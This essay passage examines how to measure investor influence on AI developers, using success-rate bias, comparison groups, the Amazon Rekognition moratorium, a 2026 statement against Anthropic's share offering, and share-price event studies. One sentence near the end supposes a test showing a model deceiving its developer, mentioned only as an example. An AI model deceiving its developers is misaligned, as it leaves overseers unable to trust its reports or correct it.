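Funds choose their own requests, and a fund that advertises its success rate has good reason to choose easy ones. Suppose one fund asks 100 companies to publish AI principles, and 84 do, though 80 would have done so anyway. Another fund asks 100 companies to give outside reviewers full access to their models, and 12 do, though two would have done so anyway. The first fund reports a success rate of 84 per cent and the second only 12 per cent, even though the first changed what four companies did and the second changed what ten did.

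Companies can make the problem worse by thanking investors for decisions made before the investors raised the issue. Thanking them is easy and pleases a shareholder whose vote the company may need. An investor should therefore ask to see a dated draft or board paper before accepting a company's thanks as evidence that its pressure changed the decision.

Joint campaigns can also inflate the count. If ten funds sign a letter and each reports the result, one change appears as ten successes.

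Success rates can understate investors' influence as well. A company that has seen investors press a rival may act before anyone approaches it. Investors may also persuade a developer not to weaken a safeguard, which leaves no new policy to count.

### Comparing companies

A comparison group gives a better estimate than a success rate. Suppose investors approach 20 companies, and nine of them adopt a policy. Of 20 similar companies that nobody approached, six adopt it too. The rates are 45 per cent and 30 per cent, so the apparent effect is:

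*(45% − 30%) × 20 companies = 3 companies*

The investors would probably report nine successes, but six of those companies would apparently have changed anyway.

Even the estimate of three is very uncertain. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the two rates runs from about −15 to +45 percentage points, which in a group of 20 is between three fewer companies changing and nine more. If the pressure had no effect and the same 15 companies would have changed anyway, investors choosing 20 companies at random would have picked at least nine of those 15 about a quarter of the time.

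A study would need about 160 companies in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between 30 and 45 per cent. The Future of Life Institute's index of leading AI developers covers only nine companies.

Norges Bank Investment Management's test of its climate engagement showed that the choice of companies matters as much as the number. Investors rarely approach companies at random. If they pick those that seem willing to listen, those companies will do better than the others even if the investors' letters have no effect.

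With so few developers, an investor has to rely more on evidence from inside each company, and a simple calculation can help to weigh it. Suppose an investor initially puts the chance that its letter caused a change at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4. It then sees a board paper that discusses the letter at length. If such a paper is four times as likely to exist when the letter caused the change as when it did not, the odds become 4 to 4, or 50 per cent. A public thank-you might be only 1.2 times as likely when the letter caused the change, which would raise the chance from 20 to 23 per cent. These ratios are guesses, but writing them down lets other people challenge them.

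### Amazon and facial recognition

Amazon's decision to stop police using its facial recognition software, Rekognition, is an older case about use rather than alignment, but outsiders can check much of what happened. Rekognition can compare a face in one image with faces in others. In May 2019 Amazon's shareholders voted on two proposals about it. A ban on sales to governments won about 2 per cent of the vote, according to GeekWire. A request for a report on the risks to civil and human rights won 28 per cent, or 37 per cent excluding shares controlled by the chief executive, Jeff Bezos, according to Open MIC's *In Strong Showing for First-of-its-Kind Shareholder Proposal*. Open MIC, a non-profit that campaigns on technology companies, organised that proposal.

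Support for the report rose to 31.9 per cent in 2020, according to a shareholder notice on the website of PRI, an investor network backed by the United Nations. Shareholders voted on 27 May, and on 10 June Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition. Someone looking only at those dates could conclude that shareholder pressure led to the moratorium.

But a Minneapolis police officer had killed George Floyd on 25 May, and protests had spread across the country. IBM announced on 8 June that it was leaving the facial recognition business, and Microsoft said on 11 June that it would not sell the technology to police until there was a federal law. One investor, in an explanation of its vote published on PRI's website, linked Amazon's decision to the protests and to earlier moves by other technology companies. Civil rights groups and some Amazon staff had also been campaigning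 against police use of the software since 2018.

The moratorium is also closer to the ban that almost all shareholders rejected in 2019 than to the report that about a third of them wanted. Amazon continued to oppose the report. Data Center Dynamics reported that in 2022 its board recommended voting against all 15 shareholder resolutions, including the one on Rekognition. In its reply to that resolution, Amazon said the moratorium would give governments time to write suitable rules, and accused the proponent of repeating "the same years-old claims and mischaracterizations".

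The yearly votes also suggest that shareholders were not the main cause. Support for the report was only about four percentage points higher in 2020 than in 2019, when Amazon had imposed no moratorium. The big difference in 2020 was the protests. Support then grew to 34.3 per cent in 2021, according to *Rekognition* by ICCR, a coalition of mostly religious investors, and to 40.7 per cent in 2022, according to a later ICCR filing. The board still refused the report. Shareholders therefore probably had at most a small effect on the decision of June 2020. They may have helped by making directors study the problem before the protests began, which the board's papers from 2019 could confirm.

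The moratorium went beyond disclosure because it restricted what police could do with the software, but its scope was limited. Amazon described it in 2022 as covering police use of the facial comparison feature in criminal investigations. ICCR complained that it was unclear whether the moratorium covered other government agencies, and noted that 19 of 24 federal agencies surveyed in 2021 used some form of facial recognition, though not necessarily Amazon's.

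Amazon also extended the moratorium indefinitely in 2021, beyond its original term, according to another notice on PRI's website. Shareholders kept pressing for the report, but support slipped slightly in 2023, and Amazon did not contact Open MIC about any of the proposals Open MIC backed that year, according to the group's *Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2023). In January 2024 the news site FedScoop reported that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition. Amazon replied that it had not relaxed the moratorium and that the software has many features besides facial comparison. A shareholder checking whether a similar promise from an AI developer has lasted should therefore ask which features, customers and uses the promise covers.

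### The statement against Anthropic's share sale

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The first signatories included Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible, and Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, whose index ranks Anthropic first. Oliver Hart, the Nobel economist who co-wrote *Exit versus Voice*, also signed. The center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reported more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November.

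According to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026), the center's three main charges were that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, that it weakened its safety policy in February, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

Anthropic's record share sale is a poor test of whether investors ignored the statement, because they had little time to react to it. *Anthropic IPO set to price at the top of its range* (Dina, 2026) reported that the banks planned to stop taking orders at 4 p.m. in New York on 17 November, the day before the statement appeared. By the previous Sunday, investors had already asked for almost seven times as many shares as were on offer. Their orders were not binding, so they could still withdraw, but the banks set the price on the day the statement appeared, which left investors only hours to reconsider.

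A sale with that many orders can also lose many buyers without shrinking. Investors ordered almost $500 billion of stock when about $81 billion was for sale, according to *Anthropic's IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders* (Ehsan, 2026). They had padded their orders, as investors commonly do when they expect to receive only part of what they request. If only a third of the total, or $167 billion, was genuine and half of that demand was then withdrawn in protest, the remaining $83 billion would still have covered the sale, although the banks might have had to accept a lower price.

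Krudy (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* that the shares sold for $83, above the advertised range of $70 to $78, and that Anthropic raised the number on offer from 825 million to 980 million. This makes a large withdrawal unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one, because nobody knows whether the price would have been $84 without the statement.

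Investors may also have taken the criticism seriously before the statement. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause nine months earlier, and its prospectus warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society", as McQue reported. Investors who worried about this could have stayed out from the start or offered less. Others may have agreed with every charge and bought anyway, since much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. The charge that Anthropic is racing to build self-improving AI might have attracted buyers who expected the race to be profitable.

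Better evidence would come from the banks' records of which investors cut or cancelled orders after the statement appeared, and what price the rest were willing to pay. Minutes from investment committees could show whether alignment affected their decisions. Large US investment managers must publish most of their holdings within 45 days of each quarter's end, so outsiders should be able to see by mid-February 2027 which institutions held Anthropic shares at the end of December. However, those filings don't include reasons, and some funds may have decided not to buy because of the price.

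None of this evidence would show whether the statement changed Anthropic's practice. About two weeks after the statement appeared, Anthropic delayed the release of its next model on safety grounds. The delay could have been a response, but the statement had called on people to "reject" what it described as Anthropic's attempt to amass power. It did not call for a delay or for anything else an outsider could check. Amodei had also been arguing since September that companies should pace the development of new models. Unless an internal document connects the delay to the statement, the statement should get little of the credit.

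### What share prices can reveal

An event study measures how a share price responds to news. A researcher estimates how the share usually moves with the market, uses this to predict its return around the announcement, and subtracts:

*Abnormal return = actual return − return predicted from the market*

The method works badly for the statement because Anthropic's shares had no trading history when it appeared. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that they closed above the offer price on 19 November, even though the main US indexes fell to seven-month lows. New shares often rise on their first day because banks tend to set the offer price low, so the rise is weak evidence of what buyers thought of the criticism.

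Later prices are no easier to interpret. On 24 November the shares fell below $83 before the market opened (Reuters, *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels*, 2026). How much of this fall a critic could present as a delayed response to the statement depends on the benchmark. Anthropic fell 9 per cent that morning, while CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power for AI, each fell about 8 per cent (Moadel, *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*, 2026). Anthropic's abnormal return was only about −1 percentage point relative to those two companies, but more than −7 points relative to the Nasdaq 100 index, which was down 1.6 per cent. By 4 December the shares were back at $91.88 after rising 11 per cent in one day (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*, 2026).

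Researchers can get more reliable results by averaging many similar events. Gunther Capelle-Blancard and Marie-Aude Laguna did this in a 2010 study of 64 explosions at chemical plants and refineries between 1990 and 2005. The companies lost 1.3 per cent of their market value on average over the following two days, and more when the accident killed people or released toxic chemicals. So investors react to safety failures, at least when the damage is obvious and the company is likely to pay for some of it. The effect on the share price could be much smaller when a test shows a model deceiving its developer, because nobody has been injured.

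A share-price reaction to an announcement would also be harder to detect. If an AI developer's shares typically move 4 per cent a day for reasons unrelated to the wider market, or about 5.7 per cent over two days, a single announcement would have to move the price by about 11 per cent over two days before chance became an unlikely explanation. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, that is $165 billion. Averaging 64 independent announcements would lower the threshold to about 1.4 per cent, but developers would have to make 64 comparable announcements.

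Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang compared the daily stock returns of US companies after ChatGPT's release. Returns were 0.4 percentage points higher at companies where generative AI could do more of the workers' tasks than at companies where it could do fewer. This is evidence that investors respond quickly to what AI can do, but the study did not test whether they care how safely developers build it. Other news about the same industries could also have affected the result.

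Alphabet's shares fell almost 8 per cent on 8 February 2023, after its Bard chatbot made a factual error in an advertisement. Investors may have been reacting to the model's unreliability, or they may have worried that Google would lose customers to Microsoft, which had demonstrated its own AI search engine the day before. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need cases in which a developer reported a serious alignment failure while its products and its rivals' products stayed the same.
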